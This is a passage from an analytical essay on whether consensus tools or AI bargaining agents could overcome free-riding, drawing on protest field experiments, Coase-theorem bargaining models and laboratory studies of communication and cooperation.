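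This result gives some reason to doubt that publishing willingness will be enough. The canvassers shared a goal and received much the same information that a schedule of willingness would contain, and on average they responded by doing less.

Doing less when others do more is not always free-riding. Cantoni and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the Hong Kong result and call their evidence for each suggestive. The first is free-riding. A march may need only a certain turnout to show that the movement is strong, so a student who expects plenty of others can stay home without harming it. More altruistic students were more likely to march than other students with similar politics, which fits this explanation. The second is fear, because students thought a larger march was more likely to provoke a crackdown. The third is reputation, since marching in a smaller crowd is better proof of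 commitment. Students who marched after learning that fewer classmates planned to go had more strongly anti-authoritarian friends than other marchers did.

The strict free-rider problem does not fit the result either, because if withholding is always better, news about other people should not affect the decision. The students behaved more like residents in the version of the lawsuit that needs six contributors, where a resident pays if he expects to be pivotal, meaning that his contribution decides whether the suit goes ahead.

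### Online networks and friends

The best evidence that easier coordination produces protest comes from Russia. In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) studied VK, the country's dominant social network, during a wave of protests in 2011. Cities where people like to protest may also be cities where people like to join networks, so the researchers used an accident of VK's early history, the home towns of the students who had been at university with its founder. As a check, they took account of the towns that had sent students to the same university several years earlier or later, which had similar links to the university but no link to the founder's classmates.

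Enikolopov and colleagues estimate that a 10 per cent increase in VK's penetration raised the probability of a protest by 4.6 per cent and the number of protesters by 19 per cent. A corrigendum to the article was published online in 2023, so these percentages are best taken as approximate.

Support for the government rose where VK spread, so VK did not lead to protests by turning people against the government. The researchers instead attribute the protests to easier coordination. They also found fewer protests in cities where users were split between VK and Facebook, which makes sense if people need a common place to organise. VK's effect also had a threshold, as one would expect if a network helps organisers only once enough people use it.

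These findings support the coordination view but not the idea that people lacked agreement, since VK had no procedure for finding common ground. A consensus tool could share VK's main advantage if it brought a whole city to one page and let people use that page to arrange when and where to meet.

*Does Social Media Promote Protests?* (FREE Policy Briefs, 2015), which summarises an earlier version of the study, suggests that social media should have similar effects on volunteering and crowdfunding. This is plausible where people hold back because they are unsure whether others will take part, or because organising is difficult. It is less plausible for the residents' legal fund in the version where every dollar helps.

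The Russian and Hong Kong studies also measured different things. Cantoni and colleagues point out that as a network spreads, people learn when and where a protest will be, what is going on in the country, and how many others will come. The Russian estimate combines these effects. Only the Hong Kong experiment isolated the effect of beliefs about other people's turnout, which was negative.

Other research suggests that it matters who the other people are. For *Persistent Political Engagement* (2021), Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues returned to the same university the following year and analysed data on 849 students. They offered a random selection of students HK$350, a little over US$40, to spend five minutes at the 2017 march collecting information about crowd size. About 1 per cent of the students without this offer marched. The offer raised turnout by about 10 percentage points, and it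 worked equally well whether few or most of a student's classmates had received it too. It was in effect one of Olson's selective incentives.

In 2018 the researchers offered no money, but turnout was still about 5 percentage points higher among students who had received the offer the year before. That was roughly half the increase the offer had produced in 2017. The lasting effect depended on how many classmates had also received the offer. The researchers had divided students into small groups, mostly by subject and year, and varied the share of each group that received it. The 2018 gain was about 8 points where three-quarters of the group had received the offer and about 3 points where half had. There was no gain where almost nobody else had.

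Bursztyn and colleagues think that friendship explains much of this. Students who received the offer in the heavily recruited groups were more likely to report new or stronger friendships with politically active people, and more likely to carry out their plans. In groups where three-quarters had received the offer, over 40 per cent of those who planned to march in 2018 did so, although few students were in this position. Classmates in the same groups who had not received the offer marched no more than usual, which suggests that the effect came from marching together in 2017.

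The researchers reconcile this with their earlier result by distinguishing friends from strangers. News about the whole student body affects whether a student thinks he is needed at the march and how dangerous he expects it to be. A friend who is going makes the day more enjoyable and easier to arrange, and would notice if the student stayed away. A schedule of anonymous answers is news about strangers, the kind that lowered turnout among students who had underestimated how many would go. Noam Yuchtman, one of the researchers, told the American Economic Association that to keep people engaged for the long run, "you do that through social groups". He thought social media could help hold such groups together, but the experiment did not test this.

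### The critical size of a protest

A protest can change from a coordination problem to a free-rider problem as it grows. Suppose the firm will fit filters if at least six of the ten residents come to the gate. The filters are worth $100 to each resident, and an evening at the gate costs each participant the equivalent of $20. A resident's presence makes a difference only if exactly five others come, so his average gain from going is $100 times the probability of that turnout, minus $20. The table shows this gain for different beliefs about whether his nine neighbours will come, assuming they decide independently.

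| Chance that each neighbour comes | Others he expects | Chance that exactly five come | Average gain from going |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7 | 7% | −$13 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 25% | +$5 |
| 60% | 5.4 | 25% | +$5 |
| 80% | 7.2 | 7% | −$13 |

If a consensus tool raises his estimate from 30 to 50 per cent, he goes to the gate, but if it raises his estimate from 60 to 80 per cent, he stays at home. The information is equally accurate in both cases, and he wants the filters just as much.

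This would explain a good part of the evidence. Some Russian cities had no protest in 2011, so people there could not assume that one would happen without them. The Hong Kong march, by contrast, took place every year. Students who had underestimated their classmates' plans still expected about 143,000 people across the city, and those who had overestimated them expected about 186,000, though only 26,000 came. Both groups probably thought the march would be big enough, which would explain why good news about turnout did not lead even the pessimists to join. The canvassers, too, belonged to a major party that would have fought the election without any one of them.

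None of these studies followed a single protest from below its critical size to above it, so the explanation fits the results but remains untested. Cantoni and colleagues allow that the effect they measured could reverse at another level of turnout, even in the same march. They expect other people's turnout to discourage participation mainly in long-running movements, such as the campaigns for women's suffrage and civil rights. They think protesters are more likely to attract other protesters in a single uprising that will either topple a regime or fail.

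The claim that resisting a unified opponent is largely a free-rider problem is therefore too broad. People who have not yet begun to resist, and who each believe they are nearly alone, may mainly face a coordination problem. A tool that makes their willingness to resist common knowledge could be enough to start a protest. The free-rider claim is stronger when supporters expect a movement to continue without them, and for contributions such as money, where each extra dollar helps and giving does not become safer as more people give.

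An organiser who understood this would want to publish the schedule of willingness while it could still increase turnout, and stop updating it once enough people seemed likely to come. But residents who knew that he chose when to publish could take a lack of updates as a sign that enough people were already coming.

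## Why free-riding can survive full agreement and costless bargaining

News that turnout will be high can keep a resident at home if it convinces him that his neighbours will manage without him. An enforceable contract might solve this problem. If the residents could bargain and bind themselves to the result, they could settle who pays what without having to guess what others will contribute.

Bargaining among thousands of people usually costs more than it is worth. Seb Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could make it almost free. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines everyone having a personal agent that learns what its owner wants and can negotiate with millions of others. When a factory proposes to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition "in a nanosecond" and name a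 single price for accepting the pollution. Krier writes that they "solve the collective action problem instantly".

Krier thinks high bargaining costs explain why people end up in political fights over leaf blowers and factory fumes, and he gives his own unwillingness to fund the local park, a public good, as another example. If he is right about the park, lowering those costs would deal with free-riding as well as conflicts between neighbours.

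### The Coase theorem

Krier's argument rests on an idea the economist Ronald Coase published in 1960. Suppose the plant's fumes do $100 of harm to a single neighbour, and a filter costs $60. If the neighbour has a right to clean air, the firm fits the filter, because that is cheaper than buying her consent to the fumes. If the firm has a right to pollute, she can pay it between $60 and $100 to fit the filter, and both gain. The firm fits the filter in either case, and the legal right affects only who pays for it.

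The general claim is called the Coase theorem. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, give a modern version in which voluntary bargaining leads to an efficient outcome if property rights are clear and enforced, everyone has complete information, and negotiation costs nothing. An outcome is efficient when no change could help anyone without hurting someone else. Economists usually accept the theorem, although nobody has proved it in full generality.

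AI agents could help with the second and third conditions by passing on what people want and lowering bargaining costs. But Ellingsen and Paltseva point out that Coase's examples all involved two parties, one of whom harmed the other, so free-riding never came up. If the fumes reach a thousand neighbours, each can hope that the others will pay for the filter. The theorem works for them only if they all join the negotiation.

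### Joining comes before bargaining

In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (1997; final version 2000), the economists Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson argue that we can't assume everyone will join a voluntary bargain. They divide the process into two stages. First, each person decides independently whether to take part. Then those who have joined bargain with one another without friction, as the Coase theorem assumes. A person who stays out can free-ride on whatever the others provide.

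Suppose the street has only six residents. The lawsuit is worth $100 to each of them and costs $250 in total, so it would leave the group $350 better off. Those who join split the cost equally. Two joiners would drop the suit because it is worth only $200 to them together, but three or more would go ahead.

If exactly three join, each pays $83.33 and gains $16.67 overall. If one of them left, the suit would fail and he would lose that gain. If an outsider joined, he would pay $62.50 for something he already gets free. Nobody wants to change his decision, so the outcome is stable, and it is also efficient because the suit goes ahead. The three who don't pay gain $100 each, so everyone hopes to be one of them, as in the version that needs six of ten residents to pay.

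The same reasoning applies to the version of the lawsuit in which ten residents have $20 each and every dollar given is worth 30 cents to each of them. Three members who bargained together would get back 90 cents between them for every dollar they gave, so they would give nothing. Four would get back $1.20. The stable coalition therefore has four members, who give $80 in total and end with $24 each, while the six outsiders end with $44 each. Enforceable bargaining raises the fund from nothing to $80, which is still well short of $200.

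More valuable cooperation can make the coalition smaller. If every dollar given were worth 60 cents to each resident, two members would be enough to make giving worthwhile, and the fund would fall to $40. In *International Environmental Agreements with Mixed Strategies and Investment*, Hong and Karp (2012) describe this as the pessimistic consensus among researchers on environmental treaties, who conclude that treaties achieve the smallest share of the possible gains when those gains are large.

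### When nobody knows who will join

These results assume that the right number of people join. With six identical residents, nothing determines which three will pay, and each may be unsure what the others will do. Economists often model this uncertainty by looking for an equilibrium in which everyone joins with the same probability, p.

This can make sense even if nobody actually chooses at random. Hong and Karp note that a player who seems to do so may have small private reasons that the others cannot see. They also cite an American treaty negotiator who objected that academics treat negotiation as a mechanical process with a predictable outcome.

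A resident will join with a probability between zero and one only if joining and staying out are equally good for him on average. Otherwise he would always choose the better option. Joining helps him if exactly two of the other five join, because the suit would otherwise fail. If three or more of the others join, the suit goes ahead anyway, and joining costs him his share of the bill.

| Other residents who join | Gain if he joins | Gain if he stays out | Advantage of joining | Chance when p = 0.195 |
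|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | $0 | $0 | $0 | 74.7% |
| 2 | $16.67 | $0 | +$16.67 | 19.8% |
| 3 | $37.50 | $100 | −$62.50 | 4.8% |
| 4 | $50 | $100 | −$50 | 0.6% |
| 5 | $58.33 | $100 | −$41.67 | 0.03% |

The chance that exactly two of the five join is 10p²(1 − p)³, and the other chances follow the same pattern. The expected benefit of joining equals the expected cost when:

16.67 × 10p²(1 − p)³ = 62.50 × 10p³(1 − p)² + 50 × 5p⁴(1 − p) + 41.67 × p⁵

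Apart from p = 0, where nobody ever joins, the only solution is p ≈ 0.195, which makes both sides of the equation about $3.31. At that probability, at least three of the six residents join only 9.3 per cent of the time, so the suit that all six want usually does not happen.

Adding residents makes this worse, even if the lawyer still charges $250. With twelve residents, each joins about 7 per cent of the time and the suit goes ahead about 5 per cent of the time. With 10,000 residents, it goes ahead about 3 per cent of the time, although it would be worth $1 million to them. No real town would behave quite like this, since someone would surely pay $250 out of public spirit or exasperation. The calculation shows what happens if people care only about their own gain, but doesn't estimate how many people do.

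Hong and Karp find that participation can be high even among selfish people when a member's contribution is only slightly larger than what he gets back from it. He then loses very little by joining unnecessarily, so he has less reason to stay out and hope that others join.

### Why very small costs matter

Dixit and Olson find outcomes ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium. This seems odd at first, because three residents who each come out $16.67 ahead could bear a few dollars in transaction costs.

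The margin shrinks quickly in larger groups. The smallest coalition willing to sue always gains less than $100 in total after paying the lawyer, because otherwise one fewer member would be enough. Suppose the town has 10,000 residents and the bill is so large that at least 3,000 must join. If exactly 3,000 join, they share less than $100, or at most 3.3 cents each. If joining takes four cents' worth of time or trouble, each of them is better off staying out. A larger coalition is also unstable, because any one member could leave without stopping the suit. In this town, $120 of inconvenience spread over 3,000 people is enough to prevent a suit that would leave the residents about $700,000 better off.

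Uncertainty about who will join also makes the group of six fragile. If considering the proposal costs each resident more than about 76 cents, joining is not worthwhile at any probability that the others will join, and the only equilibrium in which all six behave alike is that nobody joins.

Krier expects that agents might one day do for pennies what now costs $10,000 in legal fees, but he doesn't claim they would remove every cost. Although pennies would be close enough to zero for most purposes, a few can matter when each member gains only three cents from joining. He also suggests that governments could give people vouchers for agents. A voucher that covered every expense and compensated owners for their attention would make the coalition of 3,000 possible again, but it wouldn't settle which 3,000 should pay.

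Dixit and Olson's remedy is a form of coercion, which they say restores efficiency. With a tax, for example, nobody is free to stay out.

### Whether renegotiation solves the problem

If the first round of bargaining goes badly, the residents might try again. *Dynamic bargaining with voluntary participation and externalities* (Okada, 2022) shows how this possibility can make the Coase theorem hold.

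In his example, converted here into dollars, three people have $100 each, and every dollar given to a public good returns 60 cents to each of the three. If all three give everything, each ends with $180. If one stays out while the other two bargain and give everything, those two end with $120 each and the outsider ends with $220. Each person therefore seems to have a good reason to stay out, because the outsider ends with $40 more than if all three give.

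However, the three now have $460 between them when they could have had $540. They can all gain by bringing the outsider into a new agreement and sharing the extra $80. If they split it equally, the outsider ends with $246.67 and the others with $146.67 each.

The other two can anticipate this. If they refuse to make any agreement without him, the three can start again on equal terms and end with $180 each. Since $180 is more than $146.67, the two hold off. The man who stayed out gains nothing by it, so he may as well join at the start.

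Okada's full model repeats this process for as many rounds as necessary. In each round, people who haven't joined decide whether to join, a randomly chosen member proposes a contract, and the contract takes effect if every other member accepts it. After each round there is some chance that the talks end for good. Okada proves that if this chance is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which everyone joins immediately.

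In the three-person example, the chance that the talks end after each round doesn't have to be very small for waiting to make sense. If the talks end, the two who waited have $100 each, instead of the $120 each they would have had by agreeing between themselves. Waiting is still better for them as long as that chance is below 62.5 per cent.

A large group has much less reason to wait for one holdout. If one of the six residents stays out of the lawsuit, the other five pay $50 each instead of $41.67, so they should wait for the sixth only if the chance of the talks ending is below about 14 per cent. Now suppose that 10,000 residents face a bill of $300,000. Each pays $30 if everyone joins and $30.003 if one person stays out. By waiting, the other 9,999 would each risk a gain of about $70 to save a third of a cent, so they should wait only if the chance of losing the deal is below about one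 in 23,000. Otherwise they should go ahead without the holdout, who then gets the benefit free.

The speed of AI agents would help most here. Agents that could finish thousands of rounds before anything interrupted them might bring the chance of collapse in any one round close to zero. Krier's coalition of 10,000 is therefore more plausible in Okada's model than in Dixit and Olson's, as long as everyone's agent keeps returning to bargain.

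Ellingsen and Paltseva doubt that everyone would join the bargaining. They accept that many rounds of it can produce an efficient outcome if people who join are committed and people who stay out can always be asked again. But they argue that this is not really voluntary, because it keeps reluctant people in a negotiation they might prefer to leave. For bargaining to be voluntary, they think, people must be free to leave and ignore all offers for as long as they like.

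A resident could do this by switching his agent off until the lawyer has filed the suit. The others would gain nothing by waiting for him, so they would have to decide whether to go ahead without him. The disagreement between Okada and his critics therefore depends largely on whether people can make themselves unreachable. This seems easy in a town of 10,000, since most people already ignore messages asking for money.

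Okada's result also requires binding contracts, and he assumes that a coalition can grow but not shrink. He sets aside another equilibrium, in which nobody ever takes part because nobody expects anyone else to. Even successful renegotiation may not be fair. In an earlier article, *The Efficiency Principle in Non-Cooperative Coalitional Bargaining*, Okada warned that some people may form a smaller coalition first to extract a better deal from those who join later.

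### What people did in the laboratory

Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, tested Dixit and Olson's game in a laboratory. Subjects first chose whether to take part, and only those who opted in then bargained over the public good. The results fell short of full efficiency, as Dixit and Olson had predicted, but by less than the theory implied. The difference between theory and behaviour was especially large when there were more players.

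This counts against the most pessimistic calculations, such as the 3 per cent chance for the town of 10,000. The theory underestimated larger groups by more than it underestimated smaller ones, but this does not mean that the larger groups did better.

Hong and Lim also let some subjects exchange cheap talk before playing, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and bind nobody. They found little evidence that it helped subjects reach the efficient outcome. An endorsed group statement is a form of cheap talk, so the finding gives some reason to doubt that agreeing beforehand will get everyone to take part. But it comes from one kind of game, in which the difficulty was getting people to join a coalition.

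Another experiment, reported in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010), gave the theory more support. It compared several sets of rules for coalitions, and only a few players joined when the rules required members to do what was best for the coalition as a whole. Together, the two experiments suggest that people do have an incentive to stay out, but that Dixit and Olson's model overstates how fully they act on it.

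### Better rules and the power to exclude

From the 1970s onwards, economists designed cost-sharing procedures that lead a group to provide the efficient amount of a public good even when each member pursues his own interest. Many concluded that they had solved the free-rider problem in theory. Saijo and Yamato (2008), in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, object that these designs assumed everyone would take part.

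Some procedures charge each member according to how much they value a little more of the good. This rule is attractive because someone who cares more about clean air pays more for it. A tool with perfect information about everyone's preferences might also recommend it.

In one of their examples, two people have 3 and 4 units of money. If both take part, they pay 2 and 3 units and get 5 units of the public good. If the first person stays out, he keeps all 3 units of money and still enjoys the 3 units of the good that the other pays for. Saijo and Yamato score each person's satisfaction by combining the money he has left with the value he places on the good:

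| | Takes part with the other | Stays out while the other takes part |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 4.22 | 5.20 |
| Second person | 5.83 | 6.08 |

Each of the two people would rather stay out if the other takes part, even though the procedure has set the right charges and neither person has hidden anything. Saijo and Yamato prove that none of the procedures they study can guarantee that everyone will want to join when nobody can keep non-members from enjoying the good. As the group grows, the cases in which everyone would want to join become rarer and eventually disappear.

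A person might still join if he thought his absence would lead others to stay out. In a simple version of Saijo and Yamato's model with 100 identical members, a member would join only if he believed that staying out would cause at least 63 of the other 99 to stay out too. That is hard to believe because, as Olson argued in 1965, nobody in a large group reacts to one missing payment.

Ellingsen and Paltseva show that excluding non-members from a good does not always prevent free-riding. In their example, two families live on an island without electricity. A high-quality cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a low-quality cable costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If the families bought the better cable together and split the cost equally, each would gain 8.

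Suppose one family refuses to take part. The other can buy a cable alone and keep its neighbour off it, but once the cable is in place, both would gain by agreeing a price for access. If they split the benefit of that access equally, the buyer ends up 4 ahead with the better cable and 5 ahead with the cheaper one, so it buys the cheaper one. The family that refused ends up 10 ahead, which is more than it would have gained by cooperating, and the island has a worse cable than it would have had if both had cooperated.

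The buyer could threaten never to sell access, but it would give up 10 by carrying out the threat. Ellingsen and Paltseva consider a club that commits in advance to charging outsiders the full value of access. They argue that outsiders could also commit to refusing that price, and that the two sides might then reach no deal.

The family that refuses could instead leave behind a binding offer of 1.5 towards a high-quality cable. The other family would then buy the cable, and both would do slightly better than before. This outcome is efficient, although one family ends up 10.5 ahead and the other only 5.5.

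In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen study people who are free to make contracts about their behaviour. With two people, the outcomes are always efficient, even if taking part is voluntary. With more than two, in some situations every equilibrium they regard as consistent is inefficient. This fits the theorem's history, since it worked best in Coase's two-party examples.

### Krier's own cases

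Krier's example of 10,000 residents avoids much of this difficulty because the residents are selling something. If the factory needs their permission to pollute more, it pays those who give it. A resident who stays out of the coalition gets no money and breathes the extra fumes anyway, so he has a good reason to join. The same is true in two of Krier's other examples, where a developer who wants to put up an ugly building must pay the neighbours, and a billionaire who wants to close a public beach must make an offer to everyone who would lose access.

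The danger in these cases is that someone will demand too much. Krier proposes that homeowners form a club in which each privately states the lowest payment they would accept, and the developer then pays them all the same price. He says this gives them no reason to exaggerate. That is not quite right if the price has to satisfy every owner, because the owner with the highest figure then sets it. She would gain nothing from a sale at her true minimum, so she can ask for a little more without losing anything if the sale falls through.

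Krier also suggests taxing owners on the prices they claim and making groups that block a project compensate those who lose as a result. These measures might work, but they rely on compulsion, as Dixit and Olson's remedy does.

Residents who want to restrain a firm face a different problem, because if the fumes stop reaching one home, they stop reaching the others too. Which problem the residents face can depend on who holds the legal right at the start. If the fumes cost 10,000 residents $100 each, or $1 million in total, and stopping the fumes would cost the firm $600,000, clean air is the efficient outcome.

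If the residents have a right to clean air, the firm would have to pay them $1 million for permission to pollute, which is worth only $600,000 to it, so the air stays clean. If the firm has a right to pollute, the residents must raise at least $600,000 to persuade it to stop. At least 6,000 of them would have to pay as much as clean air is worth to them, and each would rather be one of the other 4,000, who pay nothing.

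According to the Coase theorem, the air should be clean in both cases. Krier accepts that the starting rights matter, partly because poor people may sell their rights cheaply. Free-riding is another reason they matter, even if everyone is equally rich.

Selling consent can also create a free-rider problem when the buyer does not need everyone's consent, because refusing to sell becomes a contribution to the group. Suppose the law lets a firm's plant emit fumes if six of ten residents sign a form. The fumes would cost each resident $100, and the firm offers $20 to anyone who signs. A resident who expects six others to sign should sign too, since he will breathe the fumes anyway. If all ten reason this way, the firm pays $200 for permission to do $1,000 of harm, and no resident can do better by withdrawing his signature alone.

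Members of a coalition could prevent this by contracting to sell only together, but someone would have to enforce the contracts. Krier assigns enforcement to the state and its courts, and he concedes that no outside authority can enforce a contract against the state itself. Even against a firm, someone has to bring the case. Compensation for past fumes can be limited to residents who join the suit, which gives them a reason to join. A court order to stop the fumes gives them no such reason, because it also helps residents who stay out of the suit.

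## Whether talking itself makes people contribute

A contract between the residents needs a court to enforce it, but people in laboratory experiments often keep agreements that nobody will enforce. When researchers give a group a free-rider problem and let its members talk before they decide, the members contribute more, even though each would still earn more by withholding. This is the main evidence against the claim that agreement has no effect on free-riding.

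*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates of how much talking increases cooperation. Overall, average cooperation was 1.01 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals vary) higher with talk than without it, which is a large effect (d = 1.01).

Suppose residents who cannot talk give $8 of their $20 on average, with a standard deviation of $5. The table shows how effects of the size Balliet found would change their giving. The last column assumes that gifts follow a bell curve.

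| How people communicated | d | Average gift after talking | Chance that a random talker gives more than a random non-talker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forms together | 1.01 | $13.05 | 76% |
| Face to face | 1.21 | $14.05 | 80% |
| Written messages | 0.46 | $10.30 | 63% |

The bottom row is more relevant to an AI mediator that works through text. The effect there is less than half as large as it is face to face, but still well above the zero that standard game theory predicts for non-binding messages. Talk also helped more in larger groups than in smaller ones, the opposite of what Olson's argument suggests. Hong and Lim's finding that cheap talk did little to bring people into a coalition therefore looks unusual, perhaps because their subjects first had to opt in.

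Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and Cooperation*, drew on a much larger collection of 2,340 records of adults playing free-rider games with strangers. If people would otherwise cooperate 40 per cent of the time, their main estimate is that talk would raise this to about 61 per cent. They estimate that sanctions would raise it to about 48 per cent, or to 53 per cent where the same people keep playing together. These figures come from comparing different studies, so other differences between the experiments could explain part of the gap. However, separate analyses of comparisons within studies produced largely the same findings.

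The same analysis suggests that talk matters most where private and group interests conflict most sharply. Jin and colleagues measure the conflict with an index called K, which is what each person gains when everyone cooperates rather than no one, divided by the gap between the best and worst payoffs a person can get. On the street, when every dollar helps, K is (60 − 20)/(74 − 6), or about 0.59. A lower K means a sharper conflict, and talk made more difference when K was lower. The effect therefore doesn't seem limited to cases where cooperating is nearly in a person's own interest.

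### Talk and fines over a shared resource

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying people who share fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Each user gains by taking more, while the others bear most of the damage, so taking less is a contribution to the group. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) recreated this problem in a laboratory to compare the effects of agreements and fines, first separately and then together.

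Eight people repeatedly divided tokens between a market that paid 5 cents a token and a shared market that paid less per token as the group put more in: 23 − X/4 cents each for a total of X tokens. The group earned the most with 36 tokens in the shared market, when each paid 14 cents. Starting from equal shares of those 36, a person who moved one more token there gained about 7.6 cents and cost the other seven about 7.9 cents in total. If everyone followed that incentive, the shared market would grow to 64 tokens, each paying 7 cents.

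After ten silent rounds, some groups sat in a circle and talked before each further round, then returned to their terminals and decided in private. They learned the group's total but not how much each member had put in. Other groups could pay a fee to fine a member, with or without talking first. In the table, 100 per cent is the most a group could gain from the shared market beyond the fixed return.

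| What the group could do | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 37% with 10 tokens each; −3% with 25 |
| Talk before every round | Close to 100% with 10 tokens each; 62% with 25 |
| Fine each other without talking | Higher before the cost of fines, substantially lower after it |
| Talk, then use fines the group had chosen to adopt | 90% after the cost of fines |

When people had few tokens, talk alone came close to solving the problem, and they broke their agreements 5 per cent of the time. With 25 tokens each, they had more room to cheat and broke their agreements 13 per cent of the time. Even so, most people kept their word, though nobody could have identified them if they hadn't.

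Fines worked badly when people couldn't talk. Ostrom reports in *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems* that people overused them, and that some seem to have fined cooperative members in revenge for fines they had received. The 90 per cent result needs some caution because it comes from groups that chose to adopt fines, and those groups may have been more cooperative to begin with.

Experiments with ordinary public goods also suggest that talking makes people contribute more. Bochet, Page and Putterman (2002), in *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*, found that talk raised contributions more than punishment did. After they counted the cost of punishing, only talk made people significantly better off. In a later experiment on a shared resource, Ostrom and other researchers found that groups kept doing better even after they could no longer talk.

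Ostrom's groups agreed on a number of tokens for each member. After each round they saw whether the total matched the agreement, and if it didn't, they scolded whoever had broken it, without knowing who that was. A group statement that the air should be clean would give residents nothing to check. A consensus tool could come closer to what Ostrom's groups did by helping residents agree that each will pay $20 by Friday and then publishing the fund's total.

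### Promises and judging other people

Talking may make people cooperate more because they dislike breaking promises, or because it helps them judge whether others will cooperate. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) tried to separate these explanations. The experiment, at the University of Amsterdam, paired strangers and asked each to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators earned €8 each, and two defectors earned €4 each. A defector paired with a cooperator earned €12 and left the other person with nothing. Cooperating therefore earned a person €4 less than defecting, whatever the other person chose.

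| Before choosing, the two people | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| Did not meet | 21% |
| Sat together in silence for ten seconds | 24% |
| Talked for two minutes without making promises | 43% |
| Talked freely for two minutes | 77% |

Seeing the other person made no clear difference to cooperation. Talking raised cooperation even when promises weren't allowed, and allowing promises raised it by another 34 percentage points. When the pairs talked freely, 54 of the 61 people who made some kind of promise cooperated, compared with 3 of the 13 who made none.

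The researchers also asked participants how likely their partner was to cooperate. People who had talked freely cooperated more often than people in the other conditions who were equally optimistic about their partner. The researchers attribute this difference to people's reluctance to break their word, and it accounts for about 15 of the 56 points that free talk added. They attribute the rest, 74 per cent of the effect, to people recognising who would cooperate.

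This split could understate the importance of promises, because a promise is also evidence about the person who makes it. Participants predicted their partners' choices far more accurately when promises were allowed. After free talk, they rated partners who went on to cooperate 37 points more likely to cooperate than partners who went on to defect. The difference was 16 points when nobody could promise and about 2 points after a silent meeting.

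People who were going to cooperate anyway may be more willing to promise. Simin He and colleagues cite an experiment by Ismayilov and Potters in which people tended to keep written promises even when they knew the other person had never received them. But a greater willingness to promise among cooperative people doesn't explain why cooperation rose when the Amsterdam researchers allowed promises, since they assigned the conditions at random.

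The Habermas Machine would preserve very little of either effect. A resident who endorses its statement hasn't promised his neighbours anything, and he can't tell from the wording whether Ana was eager or reluctant.

Adding a box where people enter the amount they intend to give may not raise contributions. Hoenow and Pourviseh (2024), in *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas*, review three experiments in which people could state their intended contributions but could not discuss them freely. None found that this raised contributions, and in one, people gave less than a group that had no communication. A promise that residents write in their own words, under their own names, to people who can reply would probably preserve more of the benefit of discussion.

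Free discussion also seems to matter when a group has to resist someone powerful. He and colleagues describe a laboratory game by Cason and Mui in which two people had to challenge a leader together to stop him exploiting one of them. Messages that stated only an intended choice were not enough. Players needed to write freely, which let them explain why they wanted to act. A vote in Polis is much closer to a message that states only a choice.

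### People who contribute if others do

Recognising cooperators helps because many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute when they expect others to do the same. In Amsterdam, almost everybody cooperated when they felt sure that their partner would, and almost nobody did when they felt sure that their partner would defect.

People who feel guilty about letting others down can turn a free-rider problem into a coordination problem, even though the money is the same. Suppose a resident would gain $14 by withholding his contribution, but would give up $20 to avoid the guilt of letting down nine neighbours who had paid. He would rather pay if they do, so he needs only good reason to believe they will, not a fine or a contract.

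The Hong Kong students and the party canvassers seem to contradict this, because they did less when they learned that more people planned to take part. But nobody had promised them anything, and the march and the campaign probably seemed big enough without them. In most laboratory public goods games, each dollar adds as much as the one before, so a person can't tell himself that the group already has enough. Conditional cooperation is therefore more likely to help the residents' legal fund when every dollar helps than when six contributors are enough.

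Some people are already conditional cooperators, who contribute if they expect others to, so an AI mediator needs to give them reason to expect it. It could tell residents that nine of the ten say they will pay. Residents would have more reason to trust that figure if they had seen earlier promises kept, so the tool would have to keep reporting whether people paid after the discussion ended.

Expectations cannot be the whole explanation either. Hoenow and Pourviseh ran a public goods game with 216 villagers in northern Namibia, in groups of four. Each person had ten coins, and the researchers doubled whatever the group gave and divided it equally. Villagers who discussed the game first gave 5.46 coins on average, compared with 3.31 for those who couldn't talk. The researchers also paid villagers for correctly guessing how much the others would give, and talking barely changed their guesses.

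Most of these villagers already knew one another, while the Amsterdam pairs were strangers. Two minutes of talk can teach people a lot about a stranger but probably much less about someone they already know. Hoenow and Pourviseh suggest that the villagers gave more because they felt they should keep commitments they had made in the discussion, whatever they thought the others would do.

Talking also helped people understand the rules. Of the 72 people who had discussed the game, 65 answered the test questions correctly, compared with 51 of 72 in the silent condition. But better understanding did not explain the higher contributions. If an AI mediator explained a free-rider problem very clearly, some people might learn that they gain by not contributing.

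### A sense of belonging to the group

People might also give more after talking because they start to think of themselves as a group. If so, talk about almost anything should help. In a 1977 experiment by the psychologist Robyn Dawes and colleagues, groups discussed the income distribution of an American state before they faced a dilemma. About 35 per cent cooperated, compared with 27 per cent of people who had not talked, but the researchers found no effect of irrelevant talk.

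Bouas and Komorita came closer to testing what a consensus tool does. Only groups that discussed the dilemma itself cooperated more. Reaching consensus on another topic that mattered to participants did not increase cooperation, although Bouas and Komorita had thought it might do so by creating a group identity. Residents who use a tool to agree about noise, parking or even the fumes may therefore be no more willing to pay the lawyer than before, unless they also discuss paying.

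In *Covenants without Swords*, Bicchieri (2002) also compares group identity and social norms as explanations for the effect of talk, and argues for norms. On this view, people make promises during the discussion and then follow a norm of keeping them.

The Namibian experiment gives group identity more support. Groups that discussed farming before the researchers told them about the game then gave 4.14 coins on average, 0.83 more than the silent groups. This increase was nearly two-fifths as large as the one from discussing the game itself. Earlier experimenters had forbidden people to mention a problem they already knew about, which may have made the conversations awkward and could explain the weaker results in those experiments.

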